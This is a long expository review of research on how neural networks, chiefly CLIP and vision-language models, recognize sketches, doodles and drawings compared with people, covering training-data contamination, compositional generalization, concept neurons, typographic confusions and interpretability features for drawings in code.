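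Some pictures are also easy or hard for almost any viewer. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) report in *Trivial or impossible* that all the networks they studied got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's test photographs right and the same 11.5% wrong. Suppose two networks do this and each get a random half of the remaining 42.5% right, independently of each other. Each is then right about 67% of the time, and they are both right or both wrong on about 79% of the pictures, against 56% expected from their accuracies. That gives κ = 0.52, even though their answers on the remaining pictures are unrelated. Similarly, a person and a network may both fail to recognize a badly drawn dog, the person because its legs are wrong and the network because its fur is missing.

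Making different mistakes from people doesn't show that a network lacks the concept. A network could sort dogs reliably and reason about them, yet have trouble with drawings that people find easy. Error consistency is evidence about whether a network and people recognize things in the same way, but a network could have the concept without recognizing things as people do.

### Sketches made in four seconds

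Very sparse sketches allow a finer comparison, because the ways people misread them are informative. For *SEVA*, Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object from 5,563 people. For each sketch, a person saw a photograph of an object and had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw that kind of object. Then 1,709 people, some of whom had also drawn sketches, labelled 8,192 of the sketches, choosing from 1,854 labels and giving up to five guesses for each sketch.

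People's labels exactly matched the intended one 3.1% of the time for four-second sketches and 19.9% for 32-second ones. These figures are low partly because there were many possible labels and the researchers counted the extra guesses. But the wrong labels tended to be related to the right one, and more so as the sketches gained detail.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy:

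H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to label i, and base 2 gives the result in bits. If everyone calls a sketch a dog, H is 0. If the answers split evenly between dog, wolf, fox and bear, H is 2 bits. A model that always answers "dog" may be correct and still be unlike people, who see that the lines could show several animals.

The researchers tested 17 models, mostly trained on ImageNet. Like people, the models were less accurate and less certain with sparser sketches, and to some extent they had trouble with the same kinds of sketch. But even the best-matching models resembled people much less closely than one group of people resembled another in accuracy, uncertainty and how closely wrong answers were related to the right one. CLIP, trained on pictures and captions from the web, was among the most accurate models and the closest to people.

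For each model in SEVA, the researchers trained a new final step on some of the sketches and tested it on others, so the results don't show whether recognition transfers from photographs without further learning. The results therefore resemble those from the later trials of the Leipzig chimpanzees, when the animals were still getting food for correct answers. The models could also choose only among the 128 labels in the set, so their raw accuracy isn't comparable with people's. The researchers compared models with people on which sketches were hard and how the answers were spread.

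### Models that read text as well as pictures

Most recent work concerns vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. *O3SLM* (2025) reports that such models struggled with hand-drawn sketches, and it addressed this with more training, on 600,000 images paired with generated sketches. Researchers have also used these models to evaluate sketches. *SEA* (2026) scores how economical a sketch is partly by having models such as GPT-4o identify which expected parts of the object the sketch shows, so the score depends on how well those models understand sketches.

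In *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs*, Utintu, Bourouis and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers about a sketch can resemble people's without depending on the sketch. They showed nine models a sketch, gave them the object's name and a shuffled list of its parts, and asked in what order someone had drawn the parts. The models' answers were closer to the human order for objects that people draw in a consistent order, such as aeroplanes and coffee cups, than for angels and pigs, which people draw in many different orders. Across 25 categories, the correlation between how consistently people drew an object and how closely the models agreed with them averaged 0.58.

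The researchers then replaced the sketch with a blank canvas for two of the models, and neither did worse. On a measure where 1 means an identical order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.84 with the sketch, 0.84 with the blank canvas and 0.86 with no picture. The human pattern had come from what the language model had already learned about the words.

Utintu and colleagues found that some models connect words to the right places in a sketch. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each patch of the picture contributes to the answer. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B where a named part was, the peak of its attention was on that part 46% of the time. In a pilot study, this kind of accuracy dropped as the researchers moved from photographs to sparser and sparser sketches. When they asked about parts that the object didn't have, the model never pointed out the mistake and gave answers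 such as "The bell of the airplane is located at the top of the wing".

Other current models may do better with sketches than these results show, because the three commercial models in the study, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were the smallest of their families, and the open models were older. The blank canvas is useful for testing a model of any strength, because it estimates how often the model would give the same answer without seeing the picture.

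A classifier could still recognize a sketch on a blank canvas by matching its outline, and ruling this out requires a different kind of drawing. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* describes a set of 24 things, each shown in a photograph, a realistic contour drawing and a cartoon built only from line segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. A runner made of a few straight lines has almost none of a real runner's outline. A network that wasn't trained on such cartoons can match one to the photograph only by something more abstract, such as how the parts connect.

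## CLIP trained with and without drawings

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training takes thousands of pictures and their captions at a time. It adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions. To classify a picture, an engineer writes a sentence for every possible label, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and CLIP outputs the label with the highest score:

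score(j) = wⱼ · z

Here z is the picture's vector and wⱼ is the vector of the sentence for label j. Both have length one, so the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Because the labels are sentences, researchers can test CLIP on a collection of sketches without training it on that collection.

CLIP did far better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. OpenAI's model labelled 42.3% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly, and an open copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, labelled 49.4% correctly. Both models labelled about 63% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) estimates that even an ImageNet classifier that got 68% of the photographs right would get only about 14% of the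 sketches right. The web is full of drawings, so sketches may not have been new to CLIP, although many researchers took scores like these as a sign that it generalizes to styles that were not in its training data.

### Removing the near-copies

Web data can make a sketch test unreliable in two ways. The training set may contain the test pictures or near-copies of them (sample contamination), and it may also contain other pictures in the same style (domain contamination). In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues set out to remove the near-copies. They had found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, while ImageNet contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches, compared with 35% of those with no close counterpart in its training data.

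The researchers measured how alike two pictures are by the cosine between their vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test sketch t, they found the similarity of the closest picture in ImageNet:

s(t) = max cos(t, x), over all pictures x in ImageNet

They then deleted every LAION picture whose similarity to t was greater than s(t). If the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it, they would delete a LAION sketch of a dog at 0.8 but keep a sketch of a sofa at 0.5. After they did this for every test sketch, the training data were no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet is.

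This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest labelled 44.8% of the sketches correctly, down from 50.2%. The near-copies had therefore helped, but the model's accuracy was still about 30 percentage points higher than an ImageNet classifier's would be. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that some other property of the training data must explain most of CLIP's success.

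They also pointed out that the training set still contained sketches of other things. Removing every sketch would have required a nearly perfect program for telling sketches from photographs, and they were not sure what such a program should count as a sketch, for example whether to include a tattoo or a small drawing on a real object.

### Sorting 200 million pictures

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a program, called a domain classifier, for their 2024 paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One of them labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Pictures that kept fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered collages, pages of text and other hard cases. Two more researchers relabelled 3,000 of the pictures, and the majority label matched the original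 for 93% of them.

The researchers used 13,000 of the labelled pictures to train several classifiers, all built on a larger CLIP model, and kept the best one for photographs and the best one for renditions. They made both strict enough that 98% of the pictures each accepted from a check set were of the right kind. Of 200 million pictures, 57 million passed as photographs and became LAION-Natural, and 16 million passed as renditions and became LAION-Rendition. Because the classifiers were so strict, about 64% of the pictures went into neither dataset.

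They also ran the classifiers on the most heavily pruned training set from 2023. At least 6.4% of its pictures, about 11 million, were renditions. Only the sketches most similar to the test images had been removed in the earlier experiment, which left millions of others.

LAION-Natural also contains some drawings. In a further test set, 95% of the pictures accepted as photographs were photographs. If that rate held for the whole collection, nearly 3 million of its pictures would not be photographs. The true figure is probably lower, because photographs make up a much larger share of LAION than of the test set, which had equal numbers of the three kinds. Many of the wrongly accepted pictures would be mixed cases. The labelling rules also deliberately allowed some drawings. Photographs of street signs with a walking figure counted as natural, as did objects with familiar logos and high-quality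 computer renders.

Another weakness is that nobody matched the contents of the two collections. If LAION-Rendition contains more images of the tested objects, then adding renditions to a training set also adds examples of those objects, and some of the benefit would come from the extra examples rather than from their style.

### Photographs alone

The standard tests needed cleaning too. DomainNet, for example, has pictures of 345 kinds of thing in photographs and five other styles, but 101 of 1,000 pictures sampled from its painting section were natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such misplaced images with the same classifiers, then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of about 57 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned tests of photographs and seven of renditions.

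| Training pictures | Photographs correct | Renditions correct |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| A random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The number of training pictures was the same in every row, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The model trained only on photographs did slightly better than the others on photographs, so weaker vision in general can't explain it either. Its accuracy on renditions was 44% of that of the model in the second row, so more than half of the second model's accuracy on renditions depended on having renditions in its training data.

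Training on more photographs didn't close the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, comparing a model trained on photographs with one trained on a random sample of LAION at each size. On most of the rendition tests, the photograph-trained model stayed about 0.4 times as accurate as the LAION-trained model. The researchers expect the same result with larger training sets, and they write that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalization to new styles.

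"Illusion" is too strong a word for a score of 17.81%. The rendition tests have between 200 and 1,000 possible labels, so guessing would score about 0.3% on average, and a few stray drawings in the training data probably don't account for all of the difference. The same researchers found that models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so photographs must teach a network something it can use on drawings. But adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs. The boy in Hochberg and Brooks's study had glimpsed only a few pictures, without hearing their names, whereas ordinary CLIP models train on millions of renditions with captions.

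Training a new CLIP model for every such question is expensive. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried instead to remove knowledge from a model that was already trained. They adjusted its image network until another program could not tell the vectors of DomainNet pictures from those of random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned pictures. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches, but only from 32.3% to 30.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. If the procedure had removed sketches as a style, accuracy should have fallen much further on both. The procedure is a poor substitute for training without sketches, because it seems to have damaged something specific to DomainNet and also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's photographs from 80.5% to 73.3%.

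### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

The 2023 pruning experiment left open whether a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, can recognize a sketch of a dog. This would take compositional generalization, which means handling a new combination of separately familiar things, in this case a class (dog) and a style (sketch). Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested it in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by controlling which classes appeared in which styles in CLIP's training data.

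The researchers began with about half a million captioned pictures from ImageNet, nearly all of them photographs, and added photographs from DomainNet. They then mixed in different combinations of DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw doodles. DomainNet has no captions, so they wrote some from templates such as "a sketch of a lion" or "an image of a lion". For the test they set aside 15 varied classes, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light. The model had to choose among all 345 labels, so guessing would score about 0.3%.

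The table shows accuracy on the 15 classes in each style, averaged over three training runs. Every model's training data included photographs of all the classes. Kempf and colleagues kept the training sets for each style similar in size.

| Style tested | Photographs only | Other styles added, but not this one | Other styles, and this style for the other 330 classes | The same, and this style for the 15 tested classes |
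|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 28.1% | 44.3% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 41.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Quickdraw doodles | 0.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 51.5% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than half, although the training included none of DomainNet's sketches. When the researchers added the styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped with sketches, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches were the most useful addition for recognizing clip art. Since clip art is drawn, the 30.1% partly measures how well a model generalizes from one kind of drawing to another, and these differ less than photographs and drawings do. Adding other styles did not improve accuracy on paintings, possibly because paintings often contain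 about as much detail as photographs.

Training on varied styles also helped models that didn't use captions. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers, which learn only from labels, on the same mixtures. Adding the other styles raised the classifiers' accuracy on sketches from 15.0% to 27.4%. CLIP was usually somewhat more accurate than the classifiers.

### Why seeing some sketches may not help

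Training on sketches of 330 classes did not make a model better at recognizing sketches of other things, such as a lion. It scored 28.1%, against 30.1% for a model trained without sketches. When the other styles were left out of training, sketches of the 330 classes again did not help, with a score of 19.2% against 19.5% for photographs alone.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP takes a shortcut by learning which classes appear in sketches. If training includes sketches of 330 classes but none of lions, every training sketch shows one of those 330 classes. At test time, the model may then give a sketched lion a higher score for "dog", which it has seen in sketches, than for "lion", which it has seen only in other styles.

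To test this, the researchers replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of things that were not among the 345 labels. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but the style was no longer associated with any of the labels it would have to choose from. Accuracy on the tested classes rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles. The new sketches came from a different collection, so the gain might have come from their being more varied. In a further experiment, they therefore kept the new sketches in the training data throughout and gradually removed those of the 330 classes. With two exceptions, accuracy rose at each step.

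The evidence for the shortcut is stronger than the evidence that partial exposure is worse than none. The gap between 30.1% and 28.1% is hardly larger than the variation between training runs. It reversed when the researchers used a different loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) and when they used a larger base collection, though that collection already contained many sketches. Ordinary classifiers showed a clearer drop, from 27.4% to 22.2%. The jump to 36.9% is much too large to be noise. It shows that a network can score low on sketched lions because it is biased towards certain labels, even when it has learned much of what it needs to recognize them, as VGG-16 had for line drawings.

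The repair is hard to apply outside an experiment. People who use CLIP choose the labels after someone else has trained it, and nobody can ensure that the training sketches exclude everything a user might later choose as a label.

Kempf and colleagues also offer an explanation for the 2023 result. Deleting the LAION pictures closest to each test sketch removed sketches of dogs but left sketches of many other things, so the pruned CLIP was in roughly the same situation as their repaired model. The two results are similar in size. The pruned CLIP kept 89% of its accuracy on sketches, and the repaired model reached 83% of the accuracy it could achieve when trained with sketches of the tested classes. The researchers accept that other factors could have affected the 2023 result.

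They also tested how many sketches of the 15 classes were needed to close the remaining gap. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number they added and peaked only when they had added them all. If CLIP had only needed to see that lions can appear in sketches, the first few should have closed most of the gap.

### Doodles

Quickdraw doodles are much simpler than the other drawings, and the method failed on them almost completely. A model trained on every other style and on doodles of 330 classes labelled only 1.7% of doodles correctly when they came from classes it had not seen as doodles. The same model got 50.7% right on doodles of the classes it had seen as doodles, so even these simple drawings contain enough information for a network to tell hundreds of classes apart.

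Another possible cause was the captions, half of which named the style. A caption like "A doodle of a pizza" rewards CLIP for giving doodles vectors that are unlike those of other pictures, which could keep it from applying what it had learned about pizzas from those pictures. Kempf and colleagues therefore trained a model on captions that never named a style. Its vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other pictures of the same things, but its accuracy on the tested doodles was even lower, at 0.7%.

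Generated pictures have not solved the problem either. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs of each DomainNet class and used an image generator to make versions in the other styles. It reports considerable gains on clip art, paintings and sketches after training on the generated pictures, but limited gains on doodles, probably because the generator does not produce pictures that simple.

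### Shared features and circuits

If CLIP can fail on doodles even when its final vectors for them are close to those for other pictures, the problem may be in how it computes those vectors. Kempf and colleagues proposed that CLIP had learned to process doodles separately. Separate processing could work well for the 330 classes it had been trained on as doodles but be useless for doodles of lions, because the model had learned about lions only from pictures in other styles.

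To look for shared processing, the researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each picture's vector as a combination of a few features out of 4,096. For each class, they listed the most important features in two styles and counted how many appeared on both lists. Training on more styles increased the overlap by about 7 percentage points for clip art and 3 to 4 for sketches. These effects are small. The method also gave poor features for the models in the table, so the researchers used models trained on a larger base collection that already included many drawings.

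They then traced circuits, the groups of connected neurons that contribute most to a particular answer. For each class in each style, they estimated how much the score for the correct label would change if a neuron's activity were set to zero. They kept the top 10% of neurons in each layer and linked each one to the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. One way to compare two circuits A and B, such as those for dogs in doodles and dogs in clip art, is the share of neurons they have in common:

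J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 50, J is 50/150, or about 0.33. By this measure, doodles shared the fewest neurons with other styles, especially for the 15 tested classes. A second measure, which also takes connections into account and equals 1 for identical circuits, averaged 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles. Activity in the intermediate layers also differed most for doodles.

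Measurements like these can provide evidence beyond a network's answers. If the network uses the same neurons to recognize dogs in both styles, it is much less likely to have learned sketched dogs as a separate pattern.

Kempf and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their claim that sufficient sharing is "crucial" for generalization. They compared six styles, only one of which failed outright, and the 0.05 difference in circuit similarity is small compared with the fall in accuracy from 50.7% to 1.7%. Doodles also look less like the other pictures, which could cause both the separate circuits and the failure. A stronger test would make a network share its circuits across styles and check whether it then recognizes new doodles. Even a circuit that serves every style might detect only a mane-shaped outline.

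### Adding a style to a class

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* gives a mathematical account of what a network needs in order to recognize new combinations. In it, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) show that the vector for a combination must be a sum with one part for each ingredient:

z(dog, sketch) = u(dog) + u(sketch)

The change from cat to dog must also be at right angles to the change from photograph to sketch. The proof applies to ingredients with two possible values each and requires three assumptions: the classifier is linear in the vectors, it gets every combination right, and its predictions stay the same whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. With two classes and two styles, three of the four combinations are enough to train on, such as photographs of cats, photographs of dogs and sketches of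 cats.

A small invented example shows why the right angle matters. Each vector has two coordinates, with the cat photograph at (−1, −1), the dog photograph at (1, −1) and the cat sketch at (−1, 1). A classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from these three examples will separate cats from dogs along the vertical line through 0. The dog sketch is at (1, 1), so the classifier correctly labels it a dog. If turning a photograph into a sketch also moves its vector two units to the left, the cat sketch is at (−3, 1) and the boundary stays where it was, but the dog sketch is at (−1, 1), on the cat side. The same change still takes each photograph to its sketch, but the classifier mislabels the dog sketch because that change now moves vectors from the dog side towards the cat side.

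Real models fit this ideal only partly. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP and two other families of vision models, and found that sums of this kind explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the vectors, a larger share than in a network with random parameters. Models closer to the ideal tended to be better at recognizing unseen combinations. The test pictures combined properties such as shape, colour, size and position, but none of the tests paired sketches with photographs, so the explanation remains a plausible conjecture for Kempf's results.

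Varied training data seems to push networks towards this structure. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch on pictures with two labelled properties. Adding more pictures of the same combinations didn't improve recognition of new combinations, but adding more combinations did. They also point out that even LAION-400M rarely or never pairs many ordinary words, such as "melted" and "apple". *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026) reported the same pattern for image generators that had to draw combinations of shape and colour missing from their training data. These results fit the finding that training on 57 million photographs leaves about the same relative gap on renditions as training on 4 million, because extra photographs add no new combinations of class and style.

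### What a correct label reveals about the training data

Companies often don't publish their models' training data, so an engineer may have to judge from the answers alone whether a model has transferred its knowledge to a new style or has already seen that class in that style. This can be hard. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the training data included sketches of lions, and the model then labels a sketch of a lion correctly. By Kempf's figures, models trained on sketches of the tested classes were right 44.3% of the time, and models that had seen only sketches of things outside the list of labels were right 36.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.443 / 0.369, or 1.2, so the engineer's estimate should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

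A model has a 51.5% chance of recognizing a doodle if it trained on doodles of the same kind of thing, and a 1.7% chance if it didn't. The ratio is about 30, so one correct answer should raise the estimated probability that it trained on such doodles from 0.5 to 0.97. Among models like these, one that recognizes a lion in a few crude strokes has almost certainly trained on doodles of lions, even if it looks as if it has grasped something abstract about them. A larger model with more varied training might recognize unfamiliar doodles far more often, which would lower the ratio. To find out, its developers would have to train a version without doodles of lions and test it on them.

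## From pictures to words, code and typed characters

Someone who knows dogs can usually recognize a drawing of one without help, but can't work out what the word "dog" means from how it looks. Children and networks alike must learn the link between the word and pictures of dogs, if only from captions. In experiments with sketches, researchers try to rule out taught association as the explanation for success. They can't rule it out with words, but they can still ask how much the learner connects to the word. The learner may have only paired a few letter shapes with a kind of picture, or the word may give it access to everything it has learned about dogs.

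### Neurons that respond to a person and a name

Some neurons in the human brain respond to pictures of a person and also to the person's written name. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find out where their seizures began. Fine wires on the electrodes picked up activity in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had set off a response.

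They recorded 993 units, each a single neuron or a small group that they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit fired when the patient saw photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, or Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not when the patient saw a Catwoman who wasn't Berry. It also fired at the written words "Halle Berry". Only eight of the 132 units responded both to a person or thing and to its name, although three of the 21 sessions did not include names.

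Another unit fired at pictures of the Sydney Opera House, pictures of the Baha'i Temple and the words "Sydney Opera". The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the unit's activity matched what the patient took the pictures to show. The buildings' similar outlines might explain the response to the temple, but not the response to the words.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues think such responses probably come from experience, because people encounter very different pictures and words in connection with the same person. These associations can extend to other people. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a unit that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a neuron from a later study that fired at pictures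 of Oprah Winfrey, at her written and spoken name and, more weakly, at Whoopi Goldberg. A patient saw pictures of only about 14 people or things in a typical test session, so a unit that seemed to respond to just one of them might also have responded to others the patient didn't see.

A newer study recorded these neurons while patients tried to remember pictures that were not on the screen. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units in 17 patients that responded to exactly one picture. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, and the researchers call them "concept cells". The patients learned a story made from the pictures and then recalled it item by item. In the hippocampus and the amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while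 the patient was still trying to remember it, so they were not responding only to what the patient was looking at. This is closer to using a concept in thought than correctly identifying a drawing is, though it doesn't show that the cells' activity helped the patients remember.

### A Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

CLIP contains units that look much like concept cells. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one in CLIP's picture network that responds to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comics and drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". The paper compares it with a neuron for people in Inception v1, an older image classifier. That neuron responded to photographed faces, but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

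CLIP's picture network received words as pictures of text, so it had to learn from captions what the letter shapes go with. Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although it could tell Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing apart. They also found neurons that seemed to link unrelated things with similarly spelled names, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They have not ruled out coincidence, but if the pattern is real, part of what looks like an abstract idea began as a similarity in spelling.

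Goh and colleagues warn that the term "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into these units, and they prefer to compare them to topics. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds more weakly to Mike Pence, and a neuron for yellow responds to the words "banana" and "lemon". A model may also be able to recognize something without having a neuron for it. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron.

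### A dog labelled "pizza"

A neuron that responds the same way to a thing and to its name does not, on its own, distinguish between them. Goh and colleagues printed the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. A classifier built on CLIP had rated "Chihuahua" the most likely label for the original photograph, with a probability of 17.5%. With the words added, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. The researchers then tried several other texts, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

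| Text added to the photograph | Wrong label it was meant to produce | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, so an arbitrary label would probably succeed less often. "Meow" is not an animal's name, so the confusion extends beyond names to other words associated with a thing. In the Stroop effect, a milder form of the same trouble, people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP can't spend more time processing a hard picture, and its error rate on such words was very high.

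Someone who understands reference knows that the word "pizza" stands for pizza and that writing it on a picture of a dog doesn't turn the dog into a pizza. But CLIP's training rewarded it for matching pictures with captions, not for naming the main object in a picture, and a person who posts a photograph covered in the word "pizza" will probably mention pizza in the caption. The written word is therefore a shortcut, just as grass can be a shortcut to "dog". Answering "pizza" for the labelled picture of a dog may suit the training objective quite well and still be wrong for an engineer who wants to know what animal is in the picture.

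The Spider-Man neuron may respond to both pictures and words because a single process handles both, or because separate processes produce results that meet near the end of the network. To locate the processing, in *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) put misleading words on photographs and trained simple programs to identify either the object or the word from the activity in each of CLIP's layers. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the programs could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

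The researchers traced this rise to a small set of attention heads, components that pass information from the patches of a picture to the summary from which CLIP computes its answer. Switching off the heads they selected, at most about a tenth of the total, improved accuracy on a set of photographs with misleading words by up to 22% and reduced accuracy on the ordinary photographs by less than 1%. Making the same heads draw more on the patches made CLIP more likely to base its answer on the written word instead of the object, and making them draw less had the opposite effect.

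Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads in five versions of CLIP by a different method, which was to look at the pictures that activated each head most. These pictures looked alike for heads that respond to objects (a cluster of Siamese cats, for example), while for heads that respond to writing they shared little except similar words. Some heads fitted neither group. Damping the heads for writing improved accuracy by up to 46.9% on pictures with misleading text and reduced it by up to 1% on ordinary pictures.

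CLIP recovers the right answer when these heads are damped, so the misleading word had not erased what the network had computed about the object. The results also suggest that CLIP processes written words and objects separately and combines the results late in the network. Its response to the word "spider" depends partly on components it doesn't need when recognizing a photographed spider. The Spider-Man neuron is therefore good evidence that CLIP has connected the word with the pictures, but weaker evidence that it recognizes both in the same way.

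### Eyes in code and in typed characters

Language models can also process pictures as text. SVG is a code for drawings that lists shapes with their positions and sizes. In the code for a simple smiley face, one eye is a black circle of radius 5 at the point (35, 40), and a person would struggle to recognize it as an eye until a program drew the face. ASCII art builds pictures from typed characters, such as two @ signs for eyes. A person looks at the whole arrangement on a screen, but a language model receives the characters as a single sequence, line after line.

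Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied how the Claude models made by Anthropic, their employer, process these formats. Like Kempf and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into features, which are directions that tend to correspond to something people can identify. The vector of activity at some point in the text, h, is approximately a sum:

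h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction for one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Researchers can look up which pieces of text activate a given feature and try to work out what it represents.

The researchers found a feature in Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the @ signs in an ASCII face and on the circles for eyes in SVG code. They had removed every comment that might have identified the drawing or its parts. In a more advanced model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found features for mouths, noses, ears and legs in the code for a dog.

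These features depended on context. An @ sign by itself did not activate the eye feature, but it did after the top two lines of a head. In SVG code, the feature responded to eyes that came after the circle for the face, but stopped responding when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of it. SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a filled face would hide those eyes, but this can't explain the change because the model had not yet processed the face when it reached the eyes. In a human artist's drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. The model's response therefore depended on the order of the code, which someone looking at the finished dog could not see.

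The mouth feature's mistakes also depended on context. When the researchers moved the curves for the dog's mouth away from its eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. The feature seems to respond to whatever is most like a mouth, given what came before, and is unlikely to be responding to one memorized piece of code.

Training may still have taught the connections directly. Programmers often label the parts of a drawing in comments, and people often say what their ASCII art shows. Removing the comments from the test drawings doesn't remove similar comments from the training data. Kempf and colleagues compared CLIP models trained with and without a given kind of picture. A similar comparison would show how much the features depend on labelled drawings in the training data, but it would require training a language model without them.

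### Turning a smile into a frown

A feature could be active on every smile and have no effect on what the model does, just as a thermometer tracks the weather without affecting it. Researchers would observe the same activity whether or not the model uses the feature, so the activity is little evidence either way. Changing the feature distinguishes the two cases, because the model's drawings should stay the same if nothing in the model depends on it.

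The usual method, called steering, adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity:

h′ = h + s·d

A positive s amplifies the feature, and a negative s suppresses it or pushes it in the opposite direction. Tarng and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. Without steering, the model produced a near copy. When they steered negatively on a feature that normally makes the word "smile" more likely, the model drew a frown. At about half that strength, it drew a straight mouth. Steering on the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Amplifying a feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle to the face.

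The researchers had found these features using ordinary sentences about smiles and cats. A feature found in prose also changed the corresponding part of a drawing in code, in the right direction and without disturbing the rest of the drawing's style. We would not expect this if the feature's activity were only associated with smiles.

The evidence is still limited. Tarng and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and they report examples without saying how many features they tried or how often steering failed. Features that make a particular word more likely also worked better for steering than features that respond to a thing when it appears. So the best evidence for shared recognition (the eye feature) and the best evidence for an effect on behaviour (the smile feature) come from partly different kinds of feature. Steering can also push a model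 into states it rarely reaches on its own, so it shows that a feature can affect a drawing, but not necessarily how much it does so in normal use.

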